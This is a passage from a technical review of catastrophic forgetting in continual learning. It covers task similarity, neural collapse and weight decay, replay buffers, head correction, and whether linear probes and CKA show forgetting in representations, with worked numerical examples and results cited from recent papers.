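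This contradicts Hiratani's result. His formula gives an error of 2 for identical features with unrelated readouts and 0.19 when both similarities are 0.5, but in the simulations the pair with equal similarities caused more forgetting. Separate heads are a likely explanation. With one shared map, a new way of combining the same features has to overwrite the old one. A student with a new head can learn the new combination there and leave the old head alone, so its hidden layer has to change less. The networks also differ in other ways, notably that the students are non-linear, so the comparison does not prove that the heads are responsible.

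Which pairs cause the most forgetting also depends on when it is measured. Lee and colleagues recorded both the highest error on the first task after the switch and the error at the end of training. Measured by the highest error, forgetting was least for pairs with perpendicular features and identical readouts, and greatest for pairs that were very similar but not identical. Measured by the final error, it was least for exact repeats and greatest for moderately similar pairs. An experimenter who tests only at the end will therefore miss the large temporary loss that very similar tasks can cause.

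### The same grid for encoded features

Masip and colleagues varied task similarity in the feature-reader model, where every feature vector is visible. They changed how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features contributed to the labels in the same way. They used the same set-up and forgetting score as in their test with 80 features, so each task again had its own readouts.

Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks shared no features, regardless of the contributions. It grew as the tasks shared more features, with no sign of a drop at high overlap unless the contributions also agreed. The table gives the results for tasks that shared all their features. For comparison, the last column shows the squared error on A in the one-input model when the inputs are identical and y_A is 1.

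| Contribution of A's features in task B | Forgetting with separate heads | Squared error with one shared weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.21 | 0 |
| Uninformative | 0.36 | 1 |
| Opposed | 0.33 | 4 |

The two columns use different scales, but their rankings can be compared. With a shared weight vector, opposed contributions clearly cause the most forgetting, because training has to move the answer from 1 past 0 to −1, whereas the answer stops at 0 if the feature is uninformative. With separate heads, a new head can reverse the sign without any change to the feature. An uninformative feature fades because the new head doesn't use it.

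Masip and colleagues call the relation between contribution and forgetting U-shaped, although forgetting is highest in the middle. The evidence for this peak is not very strong, because the gap between 0.36 and 0.33 is small and each figure is an average over only five runs. The lower forgetting with identical contributions is much clearer.

Even identical contributions caused 21% forgetting, but a newly trained linear probe recovered almost all of the lost performance. Each new task had strengthened the features again, making their vectors about 44% longer, so the old readouts overshot. The similarity score CKA stayed high despite this loss because it ignores uniform scaling. Only the scale of the features was wrong, which matters less in classification as long as they all grow by the same factor.

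When the contributions were opposed, the vectors also grew by about 44%, and their allocated capacity rose. But this time a new probe did not recover everything, and probe accuracy fell by 16%. Masip and colleagues interpret this as repacking, a rearrangement that a new readout cannot fully undo.

Repacking is a reasonable explanation for a loss that neither fading nor lower capacity can explain, but it should not be necessary when every feature's contribution changes sign. If task A needs f₁ + f₂ and task B needs −f₁ − f₂, the same arrangement of features works for both tasks, and the new head only has to flip the sign. Repacking becomes necessary when some contributions change sign and others don't.

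The argument about random heads in the previous section implies that repeated and fully reversed tasks should do equal damage, which raises the same doubt. Lee and colleagues relied on a similar symmetry when they tested only feature similarities from 0 to 1, because a readout can compensate for a reversed feature. The equal growth in length fits this argument, but the difference in probe accuracy does not. So the experiment does not show that reversal itself causes repacking.

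When the tasks shared half their features and the alignment of contributions was also at its midpoint, the model lost 26% of its accuracy but a new probe lost only 12%. More than half of the apparent forgetting therefore came from a mismatch between the encoding and the old readout. In this model, intermediate similarity damages both the encoding and its match with the old readout, so output accuracy alone exaggerates the damage to the encoding.

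### Opposed or uninformative features?

Two theoretical analyses of small convolutional networks appear to disagree about which features are forgotten most. In *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and Liu (2025) tracked how individual features were learned across a sequence of tasks. According to Masip and colleagues, they found that forgetting occurs when a feature from the first task reappears strongly in the second but is uninformative, meaning it has no correlation with the second task's labels. All the features in their data are at right angles to one another, so this kind of forgetting does not depend on superposition.

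Wan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning*, instead found that strongly opposed tasks cause harmful forgetting. They model each task's inputs as a signal vector, which carries information about the label, plus noise. Forgetting is benign when the angle between two tasks' signal vectors is acute or slightly obtuse, but harmful when the angle is more obtuse. Their experiments on synthetic and real datasets supported this result.

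These findings conflict less than they seem to, because no angle in the analysis by Wan and colleagues represents an old feature that often appears in task B without predicting its labels. In the usual version of such a model, each input contains the task's signal multiplied by a label of +1 or −1. At 90 degrees, the old signal is then absent from the new task, which corresponds to zero overlap in the grid of Masip and colleagues. At 180 degrees, the old signal is present with its label reversed. The theory therefore can't predict whether an old feature that is present but uninformative causes more forgetting than one whose label is reversed.

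The definition also explains why Wan and colleagues find no peak at intermediate similarity. Their scale runs from tasks that agree, through unrelated tasks, to tasks that conflict. The scales of Evron, Lee and Hiratani stop at unrelated tasks. Hiratani excluded negative correlations on the ground that a network then fails to transfer knowledge for a trivial reason. Extending the formula for a shared linear map to negative correlations would give an error of 4 for identical features with fully reversed readouts, twice the error with unrelated readouts.

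Part of the disagreement would remain even if the studies used the same definitions. Masip and colleagues measured opposed and uninformative features on the same scale and found that the uninformative ones were forgotten slightly more, whereas with a shared linear readout, opposed features are forgotten far more. The order seems to depend on whether the two tasks share an output head. If they do, training on reversed labels directly overwrites the old answer, but if each task has its own head, the greater risk is that the new task doesn't use the old feature. An experiment could test this directly by training the same network on both kinds of pair, with shared and with separate heads.

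Forgetting depends on the strength of the features as well as their similarity. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analyse data in which each example mixes several feature signals with noise, and identify the signal-to-noise ratio as a key factor in forgetting. If the noise in later tasks dominates the signal from an earlier one, forgetting can persist even when the network keeps training on all of the earlier task's data.

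## What weight decay and replay do to old encodings

In the feature-reader model, weight decay shrinks even the old features that training on task B would otherwise leave unchanged, such as those that never appear in B's inputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, worked out how fast these leftover encodings shrink in an image classifier, and what changes when the network replays stored examples of old tasks. They tracked the average activation of each class, so their results describe combinations of features rather than individual features.

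### Neural collapse

Their theory starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears in a classifier's last hidden layer when training continues after the network gets every training example right. The activations of all examples in a class move close to their average, the class mean. The class means are equally far from their common centre and point as far away from each other as possible. The head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean. The head then picks the class with the nearest mean, as Kothapalli (2022) explains in *Neural Collapse*.

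For three classes, the centred means point 120 degrees apart. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), and together they span K − 1 dimensions. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 usually has 512 neurons, so a network trained on ten classes would use nine directions and leave 503 unused. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the directions in use the active subspace.

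Perfect collapse is an idealisation. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* that it occurs in certain wide networks, but *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* shows that collapse across several layers is not generally the best arrangement for a deep model with weight decay. Lanzillotta and colleagues observed the collapse pattern in networks as they trained on successive tasks with replay. When the networks had a separate head for each task, the pattern appeared within each task, but there was no fixed arrangement between the classes of different tasks.

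### Forgotten classes look like unseen ones

Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that, without replay, a network treats forgotten classes like classes it has never seen. On average, the activations for unseen classes lie at right angles to the active subspace, so the head gives every class the same average score.

To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks without replay. Every 100 steps, they projected the centred class means of all ten tasks onto the current active subspace. Shortly after each switch to a new task, the projections of the old classes dropped almost to zero and became indistinguishable from those of classes the network had not yet seen. They found the same on TinyImageNet and on CUB200, a set of bird photographs.

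This supports the hypothesis only for the directions in use. An old class can still differ from an unseen one in the idle directions, where the difference does not affect the current head's output. Anthes and colleagues trained new readouts before and after each task, and their results suggest such a difference.

### How fast the leftover signal shrinks

Once the head lies entirely within the active subspace, error signals can push the activations only along directions in that subspace, as in the feature-reader model. The part of an old class mean that lies outside the subspace gets no push and changes only through weight decay. With step size η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, and Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that the leftover part of the class mean shrinks at the same rate:

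leftover after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × leftover at the start

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the learning rate η was 0.1 and the weight decay λ was 0.0001, so each step keeps 99.999% of the signal and it takes about 69,000 steps to lose half. One task has 5,000 images. At 64 images per step, 200 passes through them take about 15,600 steps, which removes about 15% of the signal. After nine such tasks, about a quarter would remain. With ten times as much weight decay, about a fifth would remain after a single task.

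This is far too slow to explain the sudden drop in accuracy at the start of a new task. The projections onto the active subspace collapse much earlier. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) similarly distinguishes a loss of access that affects all of a network's old facts together from a slower erosion specific to each fact.

The half-life is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes that activations shrink in proportion to the weights. In a network of 17 ReLU layers without biases or normalisation, reducing every weight by a small percentage reduces the activations by about 17 times that percentage, so the half-life would be about 4,000 steps. But a standard ResNet-18 normalises the activations within its layers, which cancels much of the shrinkage, so the true rate could be faster or slower than the formula gives.

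The proof also covers only inputs in the current training data, but Lanzillotta and colleagues apply it to old inputs. Training on task B changes the earlier layers too, which can move the activation for an old input in any direction, including outside the active subspace. The leftover signal may therefore change even without weight decay, and Masip and colleagues found fading in a vision transformer trained without it.

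### Why weight decay can also help

Since a new readout can undo a uniform shrinkage, the decay matters only relative to whatever else varies in the layer. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore measure how well two classes can be separated by a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (squared distance between the class means) / (sum of the two classes' variances)

Although the *mean* of an old class has no component in the active subspace, its individual examples still scatter there. This scatter grows with M, the squared length of the current task's centred class means. If s is the factor by which the leftover signal has shrunk, the theory gives, up to unknown constants,

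SNR ≈ 1 / (1 + M/s²)

Weight decay hurts by shrinking s but helps by keeping M from growing. With M = 1 and s = 1, the ratio is 0.5. Weight decay over one CIFAR-100 task lowers it to 0.42, while doubling M lowers it to 0.33, so in this example growth in the new class means does more harm than the decay.

The class means grew from task to task in the class-incremental and task-incremental settings, but not in the domain-incremental one, where the head never gets new rows. Lanzillotta and colleagues suspected that the means grew because new rows started much shorter than the trained ones. When they gave the new rows the same length as the old ones, the growth stopped, but forgetting and accuracy barely changed. So this benefit of weight decay may be small in practice.

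A low ratio also does not prove that a linear readout would fail, because the ratio is only a lower bound on how separable the classes are. For example, two old classes might have means (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate, which is in the active subspace, and 0.2 in the second, which is not. If decay halves everything in the second coordinate, the ratio falls from 1.92 to 0.50, but a classifier that uses only the sign of that coordinate works as well as before.

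In the general theory, too, signal and scatter shrink together outside the active subspace, so an ideal linear classifier that ignores the active subspace loses no accuracy as they shrink. Real probes fall short of this ideal. The logistic regression that Lanzillotta and colleagues used penalizes large weights, so it may not make full use of a weak signal, even a clean one.

### A small buffer for the representation

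Replay brings the old classes back into the training data, so they regain a place in the active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues model an old class as a mixture of two extremes. A share π of it behaves like a fully trained class, and the rest behaves like an unseen one. As training continues, the signal-to-noise ratio approaches a constant times

r² = π² / (1 − π)²

This is above zero for any non-empty buffer, so the old classes stay at least partly separable. But the guarantee can be weak, since r² falls from 1 at π = 0.5 to about 0.012 at π = 0.1.

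The model assumes that π rises with buffer size but does not specify how fast, and the claims about the rate are inconsistent. The paper first states that r² grows faster than linearly with buffer size when tasks share a head and slower than linearly when they have separate heads. It later states that π grows slower than linearly with a shared head and faster than linearly with separate heads. The claims about separate heads conflict, because if π grows faster than linearly, r² must too. The claims about a shared head are compatible, because r² rises more steeply than π. The derivation also miscalculates the variance by treating each activation as a weighted sum of the two extremes instead of a mixture. With the correct variance, the signal is still above zero, so the main conclusion holds.

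Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the share of each old task's data kept in the replay buffer, from none to all of it. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer and a pretrained ResNet-50. Small buffers prevented most representation forgetting, which they measured with newly trained linear probes. Output forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was smaller with separate output heads. The pretrained networks had almost no representation forgetting even with very little replay.

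Part of the gap arises because the probes were trained on all the old data, while the network's own head was trained only on the buffer. The gap therefore shows how much more a better head could extract, but it may be impossible to learn that head without the old data.

Small buffers also protected the representation much less in a narrow layer. In one test, Lanzillotta and colleagues inserted a layer of ten neurons before the head and divided CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes each. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the buffer held 5% of the old data.

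| Setting | Output forgetting | Representation forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

A layer of ten neurons is too small to hold 100 classes in the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, and in this setting even newly trained probes lost considerable accuracy. A replay buffer that is large enough for a wide layer may therefore be too small for a layer with many more classes than neurons.

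*Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that replay alone preserves everything. Limiting how far activations could move during replay reduced forgetting in DER++, a replay method, from 45.1% to 26.0% on TinyImageNet. But the limit also keeps activations aligned with the old head, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the forgetting was in the representation.

Replay can make forgetting worse, as Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Replay can provably increase forgetting*. This can happen in a model that uses one weight vector for both tasks. Task A has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the correct output for both is 0. Task B has the input (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), and its correct output is 0.48. The weights start at zero, so the model already gets task A right.

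Training on B alone moves the weights to (0.29, 0.31, 0.23), for a total squared error of 0.18 on A. If the model also replays A's first input, the weights end at (0, 0.48, 0.36). The model then answers the first input correctly, but its error on the second rises from 0.31 to 0.48, which raises the total squared error to 0.23. Replay holds the answer to the stored example in place, so learning B changes the answer to the other example more. This result concerns the model's answers, so it does not contradict the theorem about separable classes.

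### Why the head needs more examples

Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that a small buffer leaves the head underdetermined, meaning that many different heads fit the stored examples equally well. Suppose a banana's activation is (1 + y, y) and a lemon's is (−1 + y, y). The variable y represents something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the photo, and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. In the stored examples, neural collapse has removed this variation, so every banana is at (1, 0) and every lemon is at (−1, 0).

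| Readout | Score for a stored banana | Score for any banana | Errors on all bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 + y | 31% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 + 2y | 40% |

These readouts all fit the stored examples equally well. Weight decay favours the shortest, (1, 0), which is wrong almost a third of the time. The correct readout has to cancel y, just as the tilted readouts for overlapping features cancelled the unwanted feature. The stored examples no longer contain the variation needed to learn this.

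Replay itself makes the stored examples collapse more. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, each task supplied an equal share of every batch. Without this balancing, the head's rows for rare classes can become almost identical, but balancing also repeats the stored images many times. A 5% buffer holds only 250 images per old task, so during the tenth task the network sees each of them about 400 times, compared with about 20 times for each new image. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that collapse was stronger with smaller buffers. The class means computed from small buffers were also too long, as if the stored examples had been pushed outward.

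They used linear discriminant analysis on TinyImageNet to test which of these errors matters. This method builds a classifier from the class means and one covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together within a class. The comparison classifier used the true means and covariance, computed from all the data. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the true covariance with the assumption that all neurons vary equally and independently, which corresponds to using (1, 0) in the example. It fell further when they also took the means from the buffer. When both the means and the covariance came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head.

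So both kinds of error are large enough to matter. But the test does not separate two possible causes, the small number of examples in the buffer and the network's repeated training on them. Comparing the buffer with an equally small set of old examples that the network had not replayed would separate them.

*When Neural Collapse Fails to Route* (Larue, 2026) provides some evidence that repeated training matters. Larue studied a network whose head has the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse built in and expands as new classes arrive. With 200 stored CIFAR-100 images, the network assigned almost all of those images to a class from the right task by the end of training, but did so for only 42.8% of test images. When it was given the correct task, it still distinguished the classes within that task quite well.

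Training constrains the choice of head, so an arbitrary choice among equally good heads cannot explain the gap. More likely, training pulled the stored images, but not other images of the same classes, close to their assigned directions. The head can therefore look well calibrated on the buffer and still fail on the old task. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (Yanowsky and Weinshall, 2026) reports that changing how examples are selected for the buffer also improved accuracy, most of all when the buffer was small.

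### Repairing the head

If the old classes remain separable, correcting the head should take fewer resources than storing more images. The simplest correction is a single number. In *What Must Replay Preserve?*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) added this number to the score of every class in the newest task, choosing it so that the network predicted those classes as often as it should. They fitted it on 500 images held out from the training set and used it to diagnose errors in DER++, a method that stores the network's scores along with each old image and later trains the network to reproduce them.

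Some of these scores belong to classes the network had not yet learned when it stored the image. Removing them from training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 14.9 percentage points, but by only 1.8 after the correction. Replacing them with a constant of −2 worked about as well as using the stored values, so they seem to help mainly by keeping the scores of newer classes low on old images. Swapping the scores of incorrect classes that the network already knew lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and still by 4.0 after the correction. The correction is a single number, so it can offset a general preference for new classes but can't restore lost distinctions between particular old ones.

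Another approach replaces the trained head with one that classifies inputs by their distances to class means. *STABLE* (2026) compares the two heads on three existing methods, using ImageNet-R divided into 100 tasks. Replacing the trained head raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 68.6% for L2P, from 27.4% to 70.4% for DualPrompt, and from 38.9% to 72.5% for InfLoRA. Gains this large suggest that much of the apparent forgetting in long task sequences comes from the trained head.

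A head fitted only to class means cannot cancel irrelevant variation, such as y in the banana example. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) therefore also stores each neuron's variance for every class, generates artificial activations from these statistics, and retrains only the head on them. Training uses this head, while a separate least-squares head makes the predictions. Separate variances don't record how neurons vary together. In the banana example, both neurons have a variance of 4, and a head fitted to artificial activations with independent neurons would again end up near (1, 0).

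Storing the full covariance takes much more memory, but an approximation may be enough. In *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026), a 35.9 MiB compressed version matched the accuracy of the full 385 MiB matrix. Stored statistics also go out of date if the layers underneath keep changing. Larue corrects for this by fitting a linear map from the previous network's activations to the current ones and using it to move the old class means. The classifier then combines closeness to the updated means with the original scores. This raised final accuracy by up to 8 percentage points without retraining the network, but many test images were still assigned to the wrong task.

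Evidence from language models suggests that leaving all repairs until the end is risky. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) continued training several models on new text, such as Korean, and measured forgetting on English, code and mathematics. Much of the forgetting came from the output rows of tokens that were rare or absent in the new text. Every training step slightly lowers an absent token's score, as it does for old classes in a shared head.

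Each gradient on an output row is tiny, but the Adam optimiser divides it by its typical recent size plus a small constant, ε. If the gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷ and ε has its default value of 10⁻⁸, the row moves at 91% of the full step size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces this to 0.1%. Raising ε for the output rows alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings tested, without worsening learning of the new text; the eighth was unstable. Switching off weight decay made little difference in the two models where Han and colleagues tried it. Editing the rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, so in these models the protection has to be applied during the new training.

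## How much is lost from the representation

The evidence that a small replay buffer protects a representation is that a newly trained linear probe still does well on the old tasks. Probes often do fairly well even without any replay, and several groups of researchers have concluded that forgetting happens mainly at the output. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A linear probe's accuracy shows what a representation encodes.
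2. Probe accuracy on old tasks falls only a little during later training.
3. Therefore, representations hardly forget.

Nobody seriously disputes the measurements behind the second premise. The disagreement is about whether the conclusion follows.

### The case for little forgetting

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) measured representation forgetting as the drop in probe accuracy between the end of training on a task and a later point. They preferred this to output accuracy because the task's old output head can fail even when the layer has lost no information, for instance if the layer's neurons have only swapped positions.

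In one test, a ResNet-18 learned ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with a separate head for each task. Right after the first task, all the networks in the table below classified 82% to 83% of its test images correctly. The table gives their accuracy on that first task after they had learned all ten tasks.

| Training | Network's own output | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.8% | 64.8% |
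| No protection, network four times as wide | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1% | 74.2% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Without protection against forgetting, the output's accuracy fell by 61 percentage points, but the probe's accuracy ended only 17 points below the network's original accuracy. Replaying 20 images per class raised the output's accuracy by 40 points and the probe's by 11. Widening the network made almost no difference to the output's accuracy but raised the probe's by nearly 6 points.

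Longer sequences of tasks seemed to strengthen the evidence that little is lost from the representation. Davari and colleagues divided a low-resolution version of ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes each. They trained some networks with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the activations for images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. In these networks, probe accuracy on the first task dropped, then slowly recovered, and ended higher than in networks that replayed five images per class. According to Wasilewski and colleagues, the finding that representations forget so little prompted several methods that address forgetting mainly by changing the classifier.

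Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They held some tasks out of the training sequence and fine-tuned the whole network on small samples of them, from 50 to 1,600 examples. They measured the representation by the average accuracy on these held-out tasks. This accuracy kept improving as the network learned more tasks, and they concluded that there "seems to be no 'catastrophic forgetting' in terms of representations".

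Preventing output forgetting also improved this measure only slightly. On 18 tasks from TinyImageNet, replaying 1,000 stored examples raised accuracy on past tasks from 39.9% to 57.7%, but accuracy on held-out tasks only from 58.6% to 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider representation learning and catastrophic forgetting largely separate issues.

Testing a network on new tasks can't show that it has retained its old ones. It could lose everything specific to task A and still get better at learning task Z, because it learns general features from each new task. Fine-tuning the whole network can also rebuild lost features, which makes the test less sensitive to forgetting.

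Zhang and colleagues in fact found clear forgetting when they could see the features directly. They constructed regression tasks whose labels depended on one of two sets of features, in alternation. They then measured how closely the weights of neurons in the first layer matched the true features, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match improved whenever the labels depended on a feature and got worse when they did not, and it levelled off at about 0.8. (The inputs still contained the unused features, so these were uninformative, in the terms of the feature-reader model, and not absent.)

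With added gates that protected unused neurons from training, the match came close to 1. On real images, the same gates closed only a third to a half of the gap to a network trained on all the tasks at once, measured after 10 to 20 tasks, so feature forgetting is probably only one cause of that gap.

### Losses relative to gains

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) gave the main reply to these papers in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They accept that the drop in probe accuracy is small, but argue that there was little to lose, because training on the task had raised probe accuracy only a little.

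Take a task with five classes, where guessing scores 20%, and some invented figures:

| | Before the task | Right after it | After later tasks | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 20% | 70% | 25% | 45 | 90% |
| **Probe** | 60% | 70% | 61% | 9 | 90% |

The probe starts at 60% because earlier tasks have already taught the network features that help with this one. The output starts at chance because nothing has trained its head yet. Measured in points, the output forgets five times as much as the representation. But both lose nine tenths of what they gained from the task. Hess and colleagues call this share relative forgetting:

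relative forgetting = (accuracy right after the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy right after the task − accuracy right before it)

They applied it to MiniImageNet, dividing its 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks in sequence and kept the last for testing, then repeated this with five random divisions of the classes. For all but the first few tasks, the representation lost nearly everything it had gained, and the share it lost was at least as large as the share the output lost.

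When a task adds only one or two points to probe accuracy, a small measurement error can greatly change relative forgetting. Relative forgetting can also be too low if later tasks improve the network's general features. In the example, if this improvement raises probe accuracy from 61% to 66%, relative forgetting falls from 90% to 40%, although the network has recovered nothing specific to the old task.

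### Leaving the task out

The first few tasks were an exception, since the probe results suggested that the network had kept a good part of what it learned from them. To find out why, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then trained a probe for that task on both networks. If both probes score 66% at the end, the first network no longer benefits from having trained on the task.

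Right after each of the first nine tasks, the network that had trained on that task was ahead by 12 to 23 percentage points, or 15 on average. By the end of the sequence, the average lead had fallen to 1 point. On the first task, where retention had looked best, the lead fell from 23.4 points to 0.1.

All nine final differences were slightly positive, so a little task-specific information may have survived. However, the errors are too large to be sure, and the nine comparisons aren't independent because they all include the same network.

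This exclusion baseline changes what the earlier results mean. Some of the 64.8% probe accuracy on the first of ten tasks would be there even if the network had never trained on that task, and Davari and colleagues did not measure how much. In their 200-task experiment, the slow recovery in probe accuracy must come from the later tasks rather than from retention, since the network had no access to the old images. The benefit of a wider network is also ambiguous, because it might retain more from task 1 or learn more general features from tasks 2 to 10.

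So the first premise is true only in a limited sense. A probe shows what a linear readout can currently extract from a layer, given plenty of labelled examples, but not when the network learned it or from which task. Figures from Hess and colleagues imply that even on an untrained network with random weights, a probe scores roughly 45% on five classes, more than twice chance.

When the two networks in the exclusion baseline comparison score the same, the first may have lost the shared features and relearned them, or it may have kept them all along because later tasks continued to use them. Hess and colleagues favour the second explanation for the first tasks, but accuracy isn't enough to tell which is correct. Equal scores show that the advantage from training on a task has disappeared, but not that its features have, because the two networks may still encode different features.

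However, even useful general features can be lost. When the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which were already very good for these tasks, training on the sequence quickly destroyed much of that advantage. Hess and colleagues suggest that the later training did not maintain these features because tasks with only five classes each could not teach them again.

The contrastive loss that worked well on long sequences did no better in their test. Networks trained with it accumulated some general knowledge but quickly lost what they learned from any one task. The same was broadly true of Barlow Twins, which learns from images without labels.

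### Repeating the test, and overlooking it

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated part of this work with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy on the fifth task rose when the network learned that task, then quickly fell back to its previous level.

Kozal and colleagues also looked at unusual training images that a network normally classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. Probes classified many of these images correctly even when using representations learned on other tasks. They conclude that the images a network memorises in ordinary training may not be the ones it memorises when it learns tasks in sequence. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned some of the unusual images itself, since it was trained on the same task's training data.

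Trivedi and Melwani acknowledge that a successful probe does not prove a network has retained meaningful knowledge of a task. They consider their test with a retrained head stronger than probing alone, but a linear head retrained on a frozen network is a linear probe on the last layer, so it has the same weakness. Only a comparison with a network that never learned the task would address it.

The same issue arises in machine unlearning, the deliberate removal of something a trained network has learned. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for removing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18. Four of them reduced output accuracy on that class to zero or near zero, but a linear probe still recognised 70% to 83% of its images. Whether the network kept what it had learned about the class depends on how much lower the probe scores on a network retrained without that class, which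 is equivalent to the exclusion baseline.

### What the loss costs

If a network loses only what was specific to old tasks, the loss might not matter for learning new ones. To test this, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task. They combined the activations of all the copies into one vector and trained a probe on it. This ensemble learns the same way as the ordinary network, but it can't lose anything because it keeps every earlier copy.

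The table compares it with several continual-learning methods. The middle column gives probe accuracy right after each task, averaged over all tasks. The last column shows how much training on the 19 tasks raised probe accuracy on the held-out task, compared with an untrained network.

| Method | Right after each task | Gain on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0% | 24.9 points |
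| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4% | 36.5 points |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5% | 24.7 points |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1% | 30.9 points |
| MAS | 79.2% | 25.9 points |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2% | 32.1 points |
| PackNet | 79.2% | 19.5 points |

Much of the gain comes from the first task alone. Hess and colleagues calculate that, excluding this gain, the ensemble accumulated almost three times as much knowledge as the ordinary network. Reducing the ensemble's activations to the size of a single network's lowered its score only slightly. This is good evidence that forgetting and representation learning are related.

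MAS, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, reduced relative forgetting but hardly improved the gain on the held-out task. One likely reason is that it also learned less from each task. PackNet forgets nothing because it reserves separate weights for each task, but its features transferred poorly. A method can therefore prevent all forgetting and still produce a worse general representation than training without protection.

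Replay with 20 images per class, about 4% of the data, gave no benefit on the held-out task. This fits the small effect of replay that Zhang and colleagues found, but the ensemble and the larger buffer helped more, so the result does not hold for every way of preventing forgetting. Even with 100 images per class, the network did little better on an old task than a network that had never trained on it.

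Learning without Forgetting did best among the practical methods, and of the three methods that don't reserve weights, it was the only one that clearly kept some task-specific information. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, too, some of what small buffers seemed to protect may have been knowledge that the network could also learn from other tasks.

Forgetting explains only part of why sequential training produces weaker representations. In a follow-up, *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-100 at random into four parts, each containing all the classes. A ResNet-18 trained on the parts in turn reached a probe accuracy of 64.6%, and an ensemble of saved copies reached 70.4%. A network trained at each stage on all the data available so far reached 74.3%, and one trained on everything from the start reached 75.2%.

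By this accounting, forgetting explains a little over half of the 10.5-point gap between the first network and the last. Hess and colleagues attribute most of the rest to co-observation, their term for a network learning better features when it is trained on the data together.

In one example using handwritten digits, a network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. It was then tested on telling odd from even in noisy images. Joint training on both tasks did better on this test than an ensemble of saved copies of the network, even though the ensemble had kept everything learned on both tasks.

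Combining several networks might explain part of an ensemble's advantage, but a single network that forgot less achieved most of that advantage on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The single network reached 79.9% when trained with Learning without Forgetting and 78.3% without protection against forgetting, while the ensemble reached 80.6%.

The ensemble could instead understate the effect of forgetting, since each copy started from a network that had already lost some of what it learned. Hess and colleagues checked this by building ensembles from networks trained with methods that reduce forgetting. These new ensembles did little or no better than the original ones, so any understatement seems to be small. Anyone who attributes the whole difference between a sequentially trained network and a jointly trained one to forgetting will therefore overestimate it.

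### Similarity between representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score mentioned earlier, needs no labels and no probe. It compares how a layer responds to the same inputs at two times. Let X and Y be tables of the old and new activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, which is why it stayed high in the toy model when all the features grew together.

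The score is hard to interpret when a change affects features unequally. Suppose two neurons encode two independent features that vary equally. The features have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), except in the last row, where the first vector is (10, 0).

| Change in the second feature's vector | CKA | Can a new linear readout recover the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold | 0.71 | Yes |
| Shrinks to a tenth | 0.71 | Yes, but with ten times the noise |
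| Vanishes | 0.71 | No |
| Vanishes, when the first vector is ten times as long | 1.00 | No |

CKA gives almost the same score when a feature becomes ten times stronger as when it disappears. In the last row, it does not detect the loss at all, because the first feature accounts for nearly all the variation in the layer.

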